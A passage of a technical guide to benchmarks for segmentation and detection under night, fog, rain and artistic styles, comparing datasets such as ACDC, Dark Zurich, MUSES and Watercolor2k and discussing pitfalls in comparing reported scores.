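A good result in one condition is a poor predictor of results in another. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network on each condition and tested them all at night. The network trained on night images scored 59.2, while those trained on rain, fog and snow scored 46.0, 40.7 and 38.0. For night driving, the night score is therefore more useful than the total for all of ACDC.

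The ACDC team filmed only one bad condition at a time, kept only the parts of each drive where it was intense, and then picked images for complexity and variety. This makes ACDC a demanding test, but its scores do not estimate how often a model fails on an average rainy day. The camera sat outside the windscreen at night and on clear days but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so images from those three conditions include any effects of the glass. ACDC also has fewer people than Cityscapes, with 1.9 per image compared with 7.0.

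### Darkness and bad weather together

Rain at night is harder than either alone, and ACDC leaves it out. MUSES, a newer dataset, includes it. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, recorded 2,500 labelled scenes in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023:

| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 333 | 334 | 333 |
| Night | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

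Every scene in MUSES also has readings from a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, a radar, and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The annotators first labelled each scene from the camera image alone, then corrected the labels using the lidar and event data, neighbouring video frames, a brightened copy of the image and a recording of the same place on a clear day. This took 4.6 hours per image. The lidar does not depend on daylight, so it can reveal a parked car or a pedestrian where the camera image is black. MUSES therefore comes closest to providing a count of the objects that a camera misses, though lidar also gets worse in fog and snow.

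Some of the pixels that a camera-only model must label correctly in MUSES show things that people could identify only with the help of other sensors, so a low score can result from the camera's limits rather than the model's. Brödermann and colleagues planned separate rankings for models with and without the extra sensors.

The dataset has 1,500 images for training, 250 for validation and 750 for testing, with each condition represented in proportion. The test set therefore has roughly 75 images for each kind of night, such as night with snow. The full test set is large enough for a stable score, but a claim about snowy nights alone rests on half as many images as Dark Zurich's test set. The team also kept the cameras in a box with a water-repellent window and wiped it regularly, so a car in daily use will often have a dirtier view.

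### Real and computed fog

Real fog is hard to record on demand, so the best-known fog benchmark is synthetic. Foggy Cityscapes applies the fog formula from the previous section to the Cityscapes images. The formula uses the distance to the object at each pixel, estimated from the two side-by-side cameras that recorded Cityscapes. The original labels stay valid because nothing in the scene has moved.

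Foggy Cityscapes has three fog densities, with β of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. If visibility is defined as the distance d at which 5% of the contrast is left, then exp(−βd) = 0.05, which gives d = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. The three densities therefore correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. Foggy Cityscapes does not cover fog with a visibility of 50 m, in which drivers have to slow down sharply. That would need a β of 0.06, three times the densest setting.

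The great advantage of synthetic fog is that only the fog changes between the clear and foggy images, so any loss of accuracy comes from it. Real recordings can't match this because traffic never repeats itself exactly. But pairing the images creates a problem when someone adapts a model to the fog. The usual experiment trains on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy versions of the same images, so the model sees the correct labels for every foggy training scene through its clear copy. In practice, nobody has a labelled clear copy of each foggy image.

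Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving contain real fog, but they have only 40 and 101 labelled images, respectively. Foggy Zurich also has unlabelled images for adaptation. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) mistakenly lists Foggy Zurich among the synthetic versions of Cityscapes, an easy error because its name is similar to Foggy Cityscapes.

Leta and colleagues trained their networks only on synthetic fog, then tested them on both synthetic and real fog. Their version of BiSeNetV2 scored 74.2 in the densest synthetic fog, but 53.5 on Foggy Zurich and 50.4 on Foggy Driving. The drop of more than 20 points can't be attributed to the fog alone, because the cameras and places also changed. Training on synthetic fog was still clearly of some use, since both networks beat earlier methods trained on unlabelled real fog from Foggy Zurich, the best of which scored 46.8 on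 that dataset.

ACDC is now the better choice for testing in real fog because it has 500 foggy test images, more than ten times as many as Foggy Zurich. The two older sets are still useful for checking results from ACDC.

### Benchmarks for detectors

Most of the datasets described so far have pixel labels that don't separate one car from the next, so they can't be used to score a detector. The extended ACDC can, because annotators also outlined each person and vehicle. On it, a Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes reached an AP50 of 14.4 at night, 19.7 in fog, 23.9 in rain and 29.2 in snow.

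Most research on adapting detectors to bad weather has used Foggy Cityscapes instead, and results on ACDC cast doubt on some of that work. Sakaridis and colleagues took methods that had improved detectors on Foggy Cityscapes and ran them on ACDC's real fog with the same settings. Two of them, DA-Faster and SADA, scored 17.3 and 19.5, below the 19.7 of the detector without adaptation. Two newer methods helped, scoring 24.8 and 23.2. Nobody had tuned the settings for real fog, which may explain part of the failure, but a user who picks a method by its Foggy Cityscapes results would also be relying on settings that weren't tuned for real fog.

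A different benchmark suits detectors that get no target images at all during training. The detector trains on 19,395 images of clear days and then faces four conditions that it has never seen:

| Condition | Test images |
|---|---|
| Clear night | 26,158 |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 |
| Rainy night | 2,494 |
| Foggy day | 3,775 |

Another 8,313 clear-day images test the detector in the conditions it was trained on. The benchmark has seven classes: person, rider, car, bus, truck, bicycle and motorcycle. Most of the images come from BDD100K, which labels objects with boxes. Boxes are easier to draw at night than exact outlines.

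The benchmark has so many test images that small differences in AP are less likely to be due to chance than on the other sets here. The clear-night images are real and are the strongest part of the benchmark. Much of the rain and fog is computer-generated, so results in those conditions call for the same caution as those on Foggy Cityscapes. The benchmark also doesn't pair its images with clear ones of the same places, so a lower score on rainy nights may partly reflect different streets or a different mix of vehicles.

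### Computer-made corruptions

Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C contain synthetically corrupted copies of the test images from Pascal VOC, COCO (a larger collection of everyday photographs) and Cityscapes. Each test image has 75 copies, one for each of 15 corruptions at five levels of strength, and all keep the original boxes. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, as well as snow, frost, fog, lower contrast and heavy JPEG compression.

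Tests on these sets take little effort and are repeatable. They can show, for example, that a detector fails under slight motion blur, which a score on real night images would not separate from other problems. But the sets are poor substitutes for night and fog. None of the 15 corruptions turns day into night, and the one called "brightness" makes images brighter. The fog is a cloudy pattern laid over the whole picture without regard to distance, so a car 5 m away can disappear as easily as one at 100 m. Foggy Cityscapes is much closer to real fog in this respect.

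Newer programs produce more convincing pictures. Cityscapes-Adverse uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, to redraw Cityscapes images in eight conditions, including night, fog and snow. Magrini and colleagues trained SegFormer on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested it on simulated and real night images. It scored 63.4 on the simulated images and 19.6 on the real ones, from Dark Zurich. The change of camera and city must account for some of this 44-point gap, but the gap is far larger than any drop the camera caused in the ACDC experiment. The model probably scored higher on the redrawn images because they look like night to a person but keep the clear edges and low noise of a daytime photograph. A high score on simulated night images is not evidence that a model will work on real ones.

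### What to use in 2026

Researchers still use most of these datasets. In 2026, Leta and colleagues reported results from ACDC's official test server and on Foggy Cityscapes, Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving. They give two overall ACDC scores for the same network. The score used in the official ranking is 75.07, calculated over all test pixels together, and the average of the four conditions is 73.58. Magrini and colleagues also used Dark Zurich in 2026.

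Dark Zurich and MUSES hide their test labels, so only their servers can score test results. Dark Zurich's challenge opened in 2020 on CodaLab, a public competition platform, and MUSES accepts test results only through its own submission system. A trial submission is worth making before building a study around either test set, to check that the server still returns scores. If it doesn't, the validation sets can be used instead because their labels are public, but Dark Zurich's 50 validation images are too few for a close comparison.

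For most studies of night driving, the best plan is to report ACDC's night score as the main result and add Dark Zurich for comparison with older work. The table lists the choices for this and other purposes:

| Purpose | Benchmark | Labelled test images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation at night | ACDC, night part | 500 | One country and camera |
| Comparison with earlier night results | Dark Zurich | 151 | A single lap in one city |
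| Quick second test at night | Nighttime Driving | 50 | Ignores the darkest regions |
| Night outside Switzerland | NightCity | 1,299 | Labels made without daytime photographs |
| Independent check of a model adapted to Dark Zurich | BDD100K-night | 87 | Probably favours easy images |
| Separating camera from conditions | ACDC, clear-day part | 500 | Labels only in the extended version |
| Night combined with rain, snow or fog | MUSES | 750 in all, about 300 at night | About 75 images per kind of night |
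| Segmentation in real fog | ACDC, fog part | 500 | Only intense fog |
| Effect of fog density alone | Foggy Cityscapes | 500 at each density | Synthetic, visibility never below 150 m |
| Second opinion on real fog | Foggy Zurich, Foggy Driving | 40 and 101 | Very small |
| Detection without target images | Clear-day detection benchmark | 35,928 in four conditions | Much of the rain and fog is synthetic |
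| Finding out which kind of image damage hurts a detector | Cityscapes-C | 500, each in 75 versions | No night, unrealistic fog |

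## Choosing a benchmark of paintings and drawings

Someone who searches an art collection for dogs wants oil paintings and ink sketches as well as photographs. A detector trained only on photographs will miss many of the paintings and sketches. In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) give the example of a search for the Queen of England, which should also return her portrait on postage stamps. They note that the creative industries archive vast quantities of material in many styles and struggle to search it.

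Art also tests what a model has learned about an object. People recognise a train in a photograph, in a hazy Turner painting and as a silhouette on a road sign, although the three share almost no surface detail. A detector that finds only the photographed train has learned a narrower concept of a train than people have. Its failure on the other two does not reveal which features it relied on, because an artist changes texture, small contours and proportions together. Burgert and colleagues had to alter photographs one property at a time to separate such effects. A network may also contain information about shape without using it to classify an image. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examines this distinction.

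### Building the three standard sets

The usual art benchmarks for a detector trained on Pascal VOC are Watercolor2k, Comic2k and Clipart1k, which Inoue and colleagues published in 2018. The watercolours and comics come from Behance, a website where professional artists show their work.

Artists on Behance tag whole projects, not single images, so a project tagged "cat" may also contain title pages and other animals. Wilber, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *BAM! The Behance Artistic Media Dataset for Recognition Beyond Photography*, trained a classifier directly on the "cat" tag, and only about 36 of its 100 most confident images showed cats. To get better labels, they trained a classifier for each label, such as "cat" or "watercolour", on a small hand-picked set and used it to score the whole collection. Paid crowd workers then checked 5,000 of the higher-scoring images, and the researchers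 kept an answer only if two workers agreed. After four rounds of this, they used the final classifier to label all 65 million images, setting its threshold so that about 90% of its positive labels would be right.

Inoue and colleagues took every image that these labels described as a watercolour containing a bicycle, bird, car, cat, dog or person, and picked 2,000 of the resulting 17,814 at random. They did the same for comics, starting from 52,790 images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then drew the boxes. Errors in the Behance labels could therefore bring unsuitable pictures into the set but could not make the boxes wrong.

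Selecting pictures by the classifier's labels probably made the two sets somewhat easier than a random sample of Behance art. A picture of a cat too stylised for the classifier to recognise could be selected only if it also showed something the classifier did recognise. Wilber and colleagues suspect that their classifier had particular trouble with cats, which had the fewest positive labels. Inoue and colleagues left out oil paintings because most show one person in the middle of the picture, which makes detection trivial.

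Clipart1k has 1,000 images covering all 20 Pascal VOC classes. The images come from two clip-art search engines and an existing dataset. The search terms were 205 kinds of scene, such as "pasture", rather than objects, in order to find images with several objects against a full background.

Inoue and colleagues counted the labelled objects in each set:

| | Watercolor2k | Comic2k | Clipart1k |
|---|---|---|---|
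| Bicycle | 27 | 87 | 36 |
| Bird | 486 | 270 | 265 |
| Car | 101 | 107 | 202 |
| Cat | 102 | 233 | 50 |
| Dog | 116 | 192 | 54 |
| Person | 2,483 | 5,500 | 1,185 |
| 14 other classes | – | – | 1,373 |
| **Total** | **3,315** | **6,389** | **3,165** |
| Objects per image | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

People make up 75% of the objects in Watercolor2k and 86% in Comic2k. Half of each set is used for training and half for testing, so if the bicycles are split evenly, the Watercolor2k test half has only about 14. Those bicycles count for a sixth of the mAP, which makes the score noisy.

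### Why watercolours are the mildest change

Inoue and colleagues tested SSD300 on all three sets, both source-only and as an oracle:

| Target | Source-only mAP | Oracle mAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolor2k | 49.6 | 58.4 | 8.8 |
| Comic2k | 24.9 | 46.4 | 21.5 |
| Clipart1k | 26.8 | 55.4 | 28.6 |

The Clipart1k scores cover 20 classes, while the others cover only six. Over those six, the Clipart1k scores average 27.1 and 48.1, a gap of about 21 points. For this detector, comics and clip art are therefore about equally far from photographs, and watercolours are much closer.

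Excluding the rare bicycles still leaves a gap of 11.3 points on watercolours and 23.5 on comics, so they do not explain the difference. The oracle may explain a little of it. The detector overfitted on Watercolor2k, so Inoue and colleagues had to train it with a learning rate ten times lower, and 1,000 labelled paintings may have been too few to show what it could reach. When they added thousands of Behance watercolours with only noisy class labels and no boxes, one version of their adaptation method scored 59.1, slightly above the oracle.

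Wilber and colleagues found the same order with a classifier, which only has to name the object in a picture. They trained one classifier on ImageNet photographs and others on each artistic medium. The classifier trained on photographs was right for 48% of watercolours, 48% of vector drawings (the medium closest to clip art) and 32% of comics. Classifiers trained on the matching medium reached 68%, 86% and 77%. Training on photographs instead of the matching medium therefore lowered accuracy by 20 points on watercolours, 38 on vector drawings and 45 on comics. The loss on watercolours was the smallest of the seven media they tested, although watercolours also had the lowest accuracy when each classifier was trained on the medium it was tested on.

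The likely reason is how the artists work. *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (2025) describes soft brush strokes and blended colours in Watercolor2k, bold outlines and flat colours in Clipart1k, and exaggerated shapes and textures in Comic2k. A watercolour of a dog usually keeps the animal's shading and proportions, while a comic artist may reduce the dog's face to two dots and a line. Comic artists also often put more figures in a picture.

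SSD300 did best on watercolour bicycles, which doesn't fit Wilber and colleagues' finding that watercolour bicycles and cars were among the hardest objects for classifiers trained on the other media. The test half has very few bicycles, so the high score may be partly luck.

### Two older sets

Cai and colleagues had already assembled two art datasets in 2015. Photo-Art-50 has 50 classes with 90 to 138 images each, about half of them photographs and half artworks. The researchers trained a classifier on 30 images per class, using features from a pretrained CNN. Its accuracy was:

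| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on art |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97% | 73% |
| Art | 91% | 89% |

The classifier's performance dropped much more when it was trained on photographs and tested on art than when it was trained on art and tested on photographs. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of art. They argue that photographs occupy a small region of the space of possible images, and that a model trained on them fits that region too closely.

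They also tested a model that represents an object as eight connected parts and learns the distances between them. As a classifier, it scored 85% on photographs and 83% on art. They took this small drop as evidence that the arrangement of parts matters more than surface appearance. The advantage disappeared when the model also had to locate the object, and its mAP fell from 89 on photographs to 71 on art.

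Photo-Art-50 is too simple for testing a modern detector. Its makers chose images with a reasonably large object, and Inoue and colleagues criticise the assumption that each image contains one object.

People-Art is harder, but it has only one class, person. It covers 43 styles: 41 art movements from the website WikiArt, plus cartoons and photographs. The test set has 1,617 images with just under 1,100 labelled people. About two thirds of the test images contain no people, so the set is a good test of false alarms.

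Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016), in *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, trained the detector Fast R-CNN on People-Art and reached an AP of 59, compared with 43 for the same network trained on Pascal VOC photographs. When they removed the part of the network that records where features lie within a proposed box, the art-trained detector's AP dropped to 40, so body layout was important for finding painted people. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (2021) still listed the full detector's result as the best earlier score on People-Art.

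A good score on People-Art does not guarantee a good score on other art. YOLO, an early one-stage detector trained only on photographs, scored 45 on People-Art, while the best network trained on that dataset scored 59. When Westlake and colleagues tested their detectors on paintings by Picasso, YOLO scored 53 and the best network trained on People-Art scored 45. The dataset's makers also note that it has no African, Babylonian, Chinese or Egyptian art, and no stained glass or photographs of sculptures.

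### COCO-O

Many detectors are now trained on COCO, which has 80 classes, so a test on six or 20 classes covers only part of what they can recognise. To cover all 80 classes, Mao, Chen and colleagues collected 6,782 images with 26,624 boxes for *COCO-O*. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car", because a search for a single object mostly returns images with one large object in the centre.

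The images fall into six domains. The table lists the AP of three detectors trained on ordinary COCO photographs. The first two are Faster R-CNN models, one with an older backbone (ResNet-50) and one with a newer backbone (PVTv2-B2). The third is DETR, which predicts boxes directly instead of adjusting anchors.

| Domain | Images | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
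| Weather | 961 | 25.1 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| Handmade objects | 961 | 16.3 | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| **Mean of the six** | | **16.4** | **24.9** | **17.1** |
| Ordinary COCO photographs | | 37.4 | 45.6 | 42.0 |

These scores use the stricter AP, averaged over several overlap thresholds, so the 23.3 on paintings can't be compared with SSD300's 49.6 on Watercolor2k. But the order of the domains agrees with the older results. The paintings, mostly watercolours, are far easier than the other drawn and painted domains, including cartoons and sketches.

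Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and found that the backbone matters most. Replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2 raised the mean by 8.5 points, while changes to the later parts of Faster R-CNN changed it by at most about two points. DETR beat the ResNet-50 detector by 4.6 points on ordinary photographs but by only 0.7 on COCO-O. Using effective robustness, a measure that corrects for accuracy on ordinary photographs, they concluded that DETR and a related detector generalise worse than older designs.

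More pretraining data also helped, and the best detector was EVA, a very large model trained on far more data than COCO. Mao and colleagues warn that such models may already have seen pictures of these kinds during training. The risk is greater now, because COCO-O's images come from the web and developers train models on ever larger web collections.

COCO-O is only a test set, so it has no standard training set for an oracle. Without one, a score of 9.8 on sketches doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the change of style and how much from the sketches themselves.

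A tester can isolate the effect of style by restyling photographs that already have labels. *SDPose* (2025), a study of how well models locate the joints of a human body, converts COCO's validation images into Monet-style paintings, Japanese woodblock prints and colour sketches, and reuses the original boxes. The content stays the same, so a drop in accuracy comes from the new style or from flaws in the conversion. But a program that restyles a photograph largely keeps its shapes, so the test leaves out the distortions that make comics hard for models.

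### What art cannot test

A detector that works on paintings may still fail on a dark road, because art lacks several of the problems a car's camera faces:

- **Depth.** Painters are free to ignore perspective, and a painting has no measured distances. It can't show whether a detector loses pedestrians at 50 m that it would find at 10 m.
- **Motion.** A painting has no motion blur and no neighbouring video frames.
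- **Sensor noise.** Brushwork does not imitate the grain of a night photograph.
- **Crowded streets.** Watercolor2k has 1.2 people per image, far fewer than Cityscapes, and one car in every 20 images. None of its six classes is a truck, a bus or a traffic sign.

Rankings can also change between weather and art. In the COCO-O results, DETR beats the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN by 4.9 points in bad weather but loses to it on cartoons and sketches. *Boosting Domain Generalized and Adaptive Detection with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with using a diffusion model to guide the training of an ordinary detector. The detector did well on other changes of domain but scored 3.2 points below an earlier method on comics.

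*Simulating Distribution Dynamics* offers a reason to treat fog and art separately, which is that fog can thicken gradually, while the change from a photograph to a comic is abrupt. Researchers increasingly report both kinds of test side by side, as *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) does for night, rain, fog and the three art sets. This is good practice as long as they don't average the results into a single score.

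### Which set to use, and how to read recent scores

For a detector trained on Pascal VOC, Watercolor2k and Comic2k work best together. They have the same six classes, the same number of images and the same origin, so the medium is the main difference between them. Watercolor2k alone leaves little room for improvement. Clipart1k adds the other 14 classes, but it has only 17 motorbikes and 21 buses in total, so its scores for individual classes may be unreliable.

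COCO-O is the better choice for a detector trained on COCO or for comparing backbones. People-Art suits a search for people in European and American painting. Labelling a few hundred pictures from a particular archive is worthwhile before buying or building a search tool for it, because the Picasso result shows how much the ranking can depend on style.

Recent papers use the 2018 sets in different ways. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, added COCO photographs to the training data. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, trained only on the 2007 part of Pascal VOC and tested on nearly every image in Watercolor2k and Clipart1k:

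| | Training photographs | Watercolor2k test images | Clipart1k test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoue and colleagues | 16,551 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Lee and colleagues | 111,830 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benelmostafa and Baroud | 5,011 | 1,997 | 999 |

All three score Clipart1k on 20 classes and Watercolor2k on six, so an average over the two mixes different class lists.

Reported scores on Watercolor2k vary widely. The detector of Lee and colleagues reached 57.5, almost as high as the 2018 oracle, without training on any art from these sets. That oracle is therefore a poor estimate of what a current detector could reach with labelled watercolours. Benelmostafa and Baroud's best method raised their source-only score from 4.7 to 10.7. Their very small detector scored only 25.4 even on Pascal VOC's own test photographs, so most of its weakness is unrelated to art.

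If a model has seen none of a set's images, testing it on the whole set is fair and doubles the number of rare objects compared with testing on half. A model adapted on the unlabelled training half can be validly tested only on the other half, because it has already trained on the first half's pictures.

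## Fixing the rules so that two results can be compared

A model can score higher than another on the same benchmark and metric and still be worse. Its makers may have trained it on thousands of unlabelled night images while the other model had none, or tested it on an easier set of images. To compare two scores, readers therefore need to know what data from the target domain each model used and how its makers obtained the score.

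### What a model may see of the target

A test protocol sets out which target data a model may use. The strictest level, which covers source-only models and domain generalisation, allows none. Few researchers work at this level. Deshmukh and colleagues classify about 60 methods for detectors, and only three of them use no target data.

A looser protocol lets developers describe the target in words, so they must know what kind of picture the model will be tested on but don't need an example of one. In *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023), Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues built a detector on a diffusion model that takes a caption along with each image. While training it on photographs, they added words such as "watercolor style painting" to the captions.

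The next level allows a single unlabelled image. In *One-Shot Unsupervised Cross-Domain Detection*, D'Innocente, Cappio Borlino and colleagues (2020) gave a Faster R-CNN the extra task of recognising whether an object is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task needs no human labels because the program rotates the picture itself. The detector takes 30 training steps on rotated copies of each new painting before looking for objects in it. This takes about 8 seconds per image.

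Unsupervised domain adaptation lets a model train on a set of unlabelled target images. Weakly supervised adaptation adds tags for each image, such as "dog", but no boxes. An oracle is trained with full labels. The table gives one mAP score on Watercolor2k for each level, all at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Kondapaneni and colleagues list the scores for UMT and H2FA R-CNN, which are earlier methods.

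| What the model gets from the target | Example | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Faster R-CNN of D'Innocente and colleagues | 42.8 |
| A description in words | Detector of Kondapaneni and colleagues | 72.2 |
| One unlabelled image at a time | Adapted detector of D'Innocente and colleagues | 52.0 |
| Many unlabelled images | UMT | 58.1 |
| Image-level tags | H2FA R-CNN | 59.9 |
| Boxes | SSD300 oracle of Inoue and colleagues | 58.4 |

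The detector with the best score received only a few words about the target, even though more information should help. The detectors also differ in their networks and pretraining, which matter more here than the protocol.

The test protocol can decide which method scores higher. D'Innocente and colleagues compared their detector on Foggy Cityscapes with DivMatch, a method designed for large sets of unlabelled images. Their detector scored 31.9, while DivMatch scored 26.9 with ten target images and 34.2 with the full set. The ten-image comparison is also uneven, because their detector trains briefly on every image it labels, whereas DivMatch has only the same ten images for the whole test.

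A method can still have more information than another at the same level. *DANNet*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues, adapts a network to night scenes using Dark Zurich's unlabelled night images and the daytime images paired with them. Without the daytime images, the network's mIoU on the validation set fell from 36.8 to 22.8. Methods that use only night images therefore need a separate comparison, as do "source-free" methods, which may not use the source images again during adaptation.

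### Validation and test scores on Dark Zurich

Dark Zurich's 50 validation images seem to be much harder than its 151 test images. Wu and colleagues give the mIoU of seven models on both sets:

| Model | Validation | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v2, source-only | 12.1 | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| PSPNet, source-only | 12.3 | 28.8 | 16.5 |
| RefineNet, source-only | 15.2 | 28.5 | 13.3 |
| AdaptSegNet | 20.2 | 30.4 | 10.2 |
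| MGCDA | 26.1 | 42.5 | 16.4 |
| GCMA | 26.7 | 42.0 | 15.3 |
| DANNet with PSPNet | 36.8 | 45.2 | 8.4 |

GCMA (2019) and MGCDA (2020) are adaptation methods by Sakaridis and colleagues. AdaptSegNet is a general method, and here it used only the night images of Zurich.

Wu and colleagues probably trained their own RefineNet for the validation score and took the test score from Sakaridis and colleagues, who report the same figures for all 19 classes. Some of the 13-point difference could therefore come from differences in training. Training is unlikely to explain much of it, because the two versions have similar scores on Nighttime Driving, 32.8 and 31.5.

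Comparing one model's validation score with another's test score favours the model with the test score, by 8 to 17 points among these seven. The difference varies too much for a fixed correction. The order of models with similar scores can also change between the two sets. GCMA is half a point ahead of MGCDA on the validation images and half a point behind on the test images.

A leaderboard that combines validation and test scores in a single "Dark Zurich" column can therefore put models in the wrong order. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 42.1 on the validation images for HRDA, an adaptation method from 2022. In such a column, HRDA would rank just below MGCDA, which scores 42.5 on the test images. When both are scored on the validation images, HRDA leads by 16 points.

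Published tables make it easy to mistake validation scores for test scores. Magrini and colleagues state in their text that they used the validation images, but the caption of their results table mentions only Dark Zurich. The table lists RefineNet at 15.2 and an ordinary SegFormer at 19.6. Someone who copied the 19.6 into a list of test results would conclude that SegFormer is 9 points worse at night than RefineNet, although it scores 4.4 points higher in the table itself. The difficulty of the validation images also explains part of the 44-point gap between SegFormer's scores on simulated and real night images.

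Comparing a validation score with a test score can also hide progress. The method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, built on HRDA, scores 52.8 on Dark Zurich's validation images, which is 7.6 points above DANNet's test score but 16.0 above its validation score. In *Ultra*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report 52.8 on the validation images and call it the state of the art. Their table omits the earlier method, although the two papers share a first author and the two methods score the same on these images and on Nighttime Driving. Neither paper gives a Dark Zurich test score.

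Tables should list validation and test scores in separate columns, and comparisons should stay within a column. A paper with a new method should report both scores, because older work may have only one.

### Networks, resolution and decoders

A newer network can add more points than a better adaptation method. On the ACDC test set, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues scored 58.7 with DeepLab-v2, 65.7 with DAFormer and 72.9 with HRDA. An earlier method, Refign, scored 65.5 with DAFormer and 72.1 with HRDA. Switching from DAFormer to HRDA added about seven points with either method, while switching methods on the same network changed the score by less than one point. Comparing the new method on HRDA with Refign on DAFormer would make the new method appear to gain 7.4 points.

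Their table calls all three networks "backbones", but DAFormer and HRDA are complete adaptation methods. Each combines a backbone with a decoder, which turns features into a map of classes, and has its own way of training. HRDA was also designed to use high-resolution images. Two papers that name the same pretrained backbone may therefore use quite different models.

Copied scores can also make a comparison misleading. With DeepLab-v2, the new method leads Refign by 10.7 points on the ACDC test set but by only 0.3 on the validation set. Refign's IoU for road is 49.5 on the test images and 91.5 on the validation images, so its two sets of results probably come from differently trained models. The 0.3-point lead may be more accurate, but only a new run with matching settings could confirm that.

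Resolution matters most for small objects. D'Innocente and colleagues shrink each image until its shorter side is 600 pixels. A Cityscapes image is 1,024 pixels high, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall shrinks to about 23. A detector that runs on full-size images has an advantage on such pedestrians that is unrelated to adaptation.

A model can also score higher at test time by labelling each image at several sizes and averaging the results. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, this raised the mIoU of Kondapaneni and colleagues' model from 54.8 to 55.9 without further training.

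Differences between networks can favour either method. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that their decoder is lighter than Refign's, which puts their model at a disadvantage. But its pretrained diffusion backbone is a large advantage, and the net effect can't be calculated without an experiment. The best remedy is to run both methods on the same network at the same resolution. If that isn't practical, each method should at least have a source-only score from its own network, so that readers can compare gains as well as final scores.

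### Settings chosen with target labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the network trains without target labels, but its developers still have to choose the learning rate, the length of training and which saved version of the network, called a checkpoint, to use. If they choose the options that score best on labelled target images, those labels have influenced the model.

Choosing the version with the highest test score raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose there are ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The effect is usually smaller among checkpoints from a single training run because they resemble each other.

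Magrini and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings on Cityscapes-Adverse, the same set of simulated conditions on which they report their main segmentation result. The average mIoU ranged from 60.9 to 63.1, and they kept the best combination. They report a gain of 1.9 points over an ordinary SegFormer, which their table lists at 61.2. But the eight scores they give for that SegFormer average 62.5, which makes the gain 0.6 points. Three of the ten combinations averaged below the ordinary model. The method also gained 0.7 points on Dark Zurich, where they had not tuned it, which is some evidence that the small gain is real.

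DANNet shows a milder form of the problem. It multiplies the network's score for each class by a weight that favours small objects such as poles and traffic lights, and one constant controls how much the weights differ. Wu and colleagues trained with a value of 0.05 but found that 0.16 gave the best predictions on the labelled validation images. Predicting without the weights lowered the validation mIoU by 4.5 points. The test score of 45.2 is more trustworthy than the validation score because the researchers could not see the test labels, but it probably still relied on a constant they had tuned on 50 labelled night images.

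One remedy is to choose the model using source images only. For their fog experiment, D'Innocente and colleagues selected the detector that did best on clear Cityscapes validation images. This keeps target images out of the choice, but clear-day scores are a poor guide to small differences at night. Of the three source-only networks that Wu and colleagues tested, DeepLab-v2 scored highest on Cityscapes, at 65.7, and lowest on Dark Zurich's validation images.

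Another remedy is to fix the settings and the length of training in advance. A third is to use a few labelled target images, disclose this, and report the final score on different images. The method then falls under another protocol, and the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same few labels.

### Weak baselines and weak oracles

Most papers report how much a method gains over a source-only model, and a poor source-only model makes that gain look larger. Adaptation methods often include improvements that would help without any target images. One is augmentation, which means changing the source images at random, for example in colour or sharpness. Another is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the network's weights. After each training step, the program updates a second copy of the weights by

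w_avg ← α · w_avg + (1 − α) · w,

where w stands for the current weights and α is slightly below 1. The averaged copy changes more slowly than the network itself, and its predictions are usually steadier.

*Align and Distill* (Kay et al., 2024) argues that the source-only model and the oracle must include every component of the adapted model except the adaptation itself. When Kay and colleagues gave a source-only detector the same augmentation and EMA as the adapted ones, its AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes rose by 7.2 points, although its training data contained no foggy images. If an adapted detector with both components scores 12 points higher than a plain source-only one, only about 5 of those points may come from adaptation. The share will vary with the detector and the benchmark.

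The oracle also improved with these components. A weak oracle makes an adapted model seem closer to the attainable limit than it is, so both errors exaggerate how well the method works.

D'Innocente and colleagues report the gain from learning the rotation task separately from the gain from adaptation. On Watercolor2k, learning the task on photographs raised the mAP from 42.8 to 46.1, and adapting to each painting then raised it to 52.0. On Foggy Cityscapes the two gains were almost equal, at 2.5 and 2.6 points, so crediting the whole improvement to adaptation would make its effect look about twice as large as it was.

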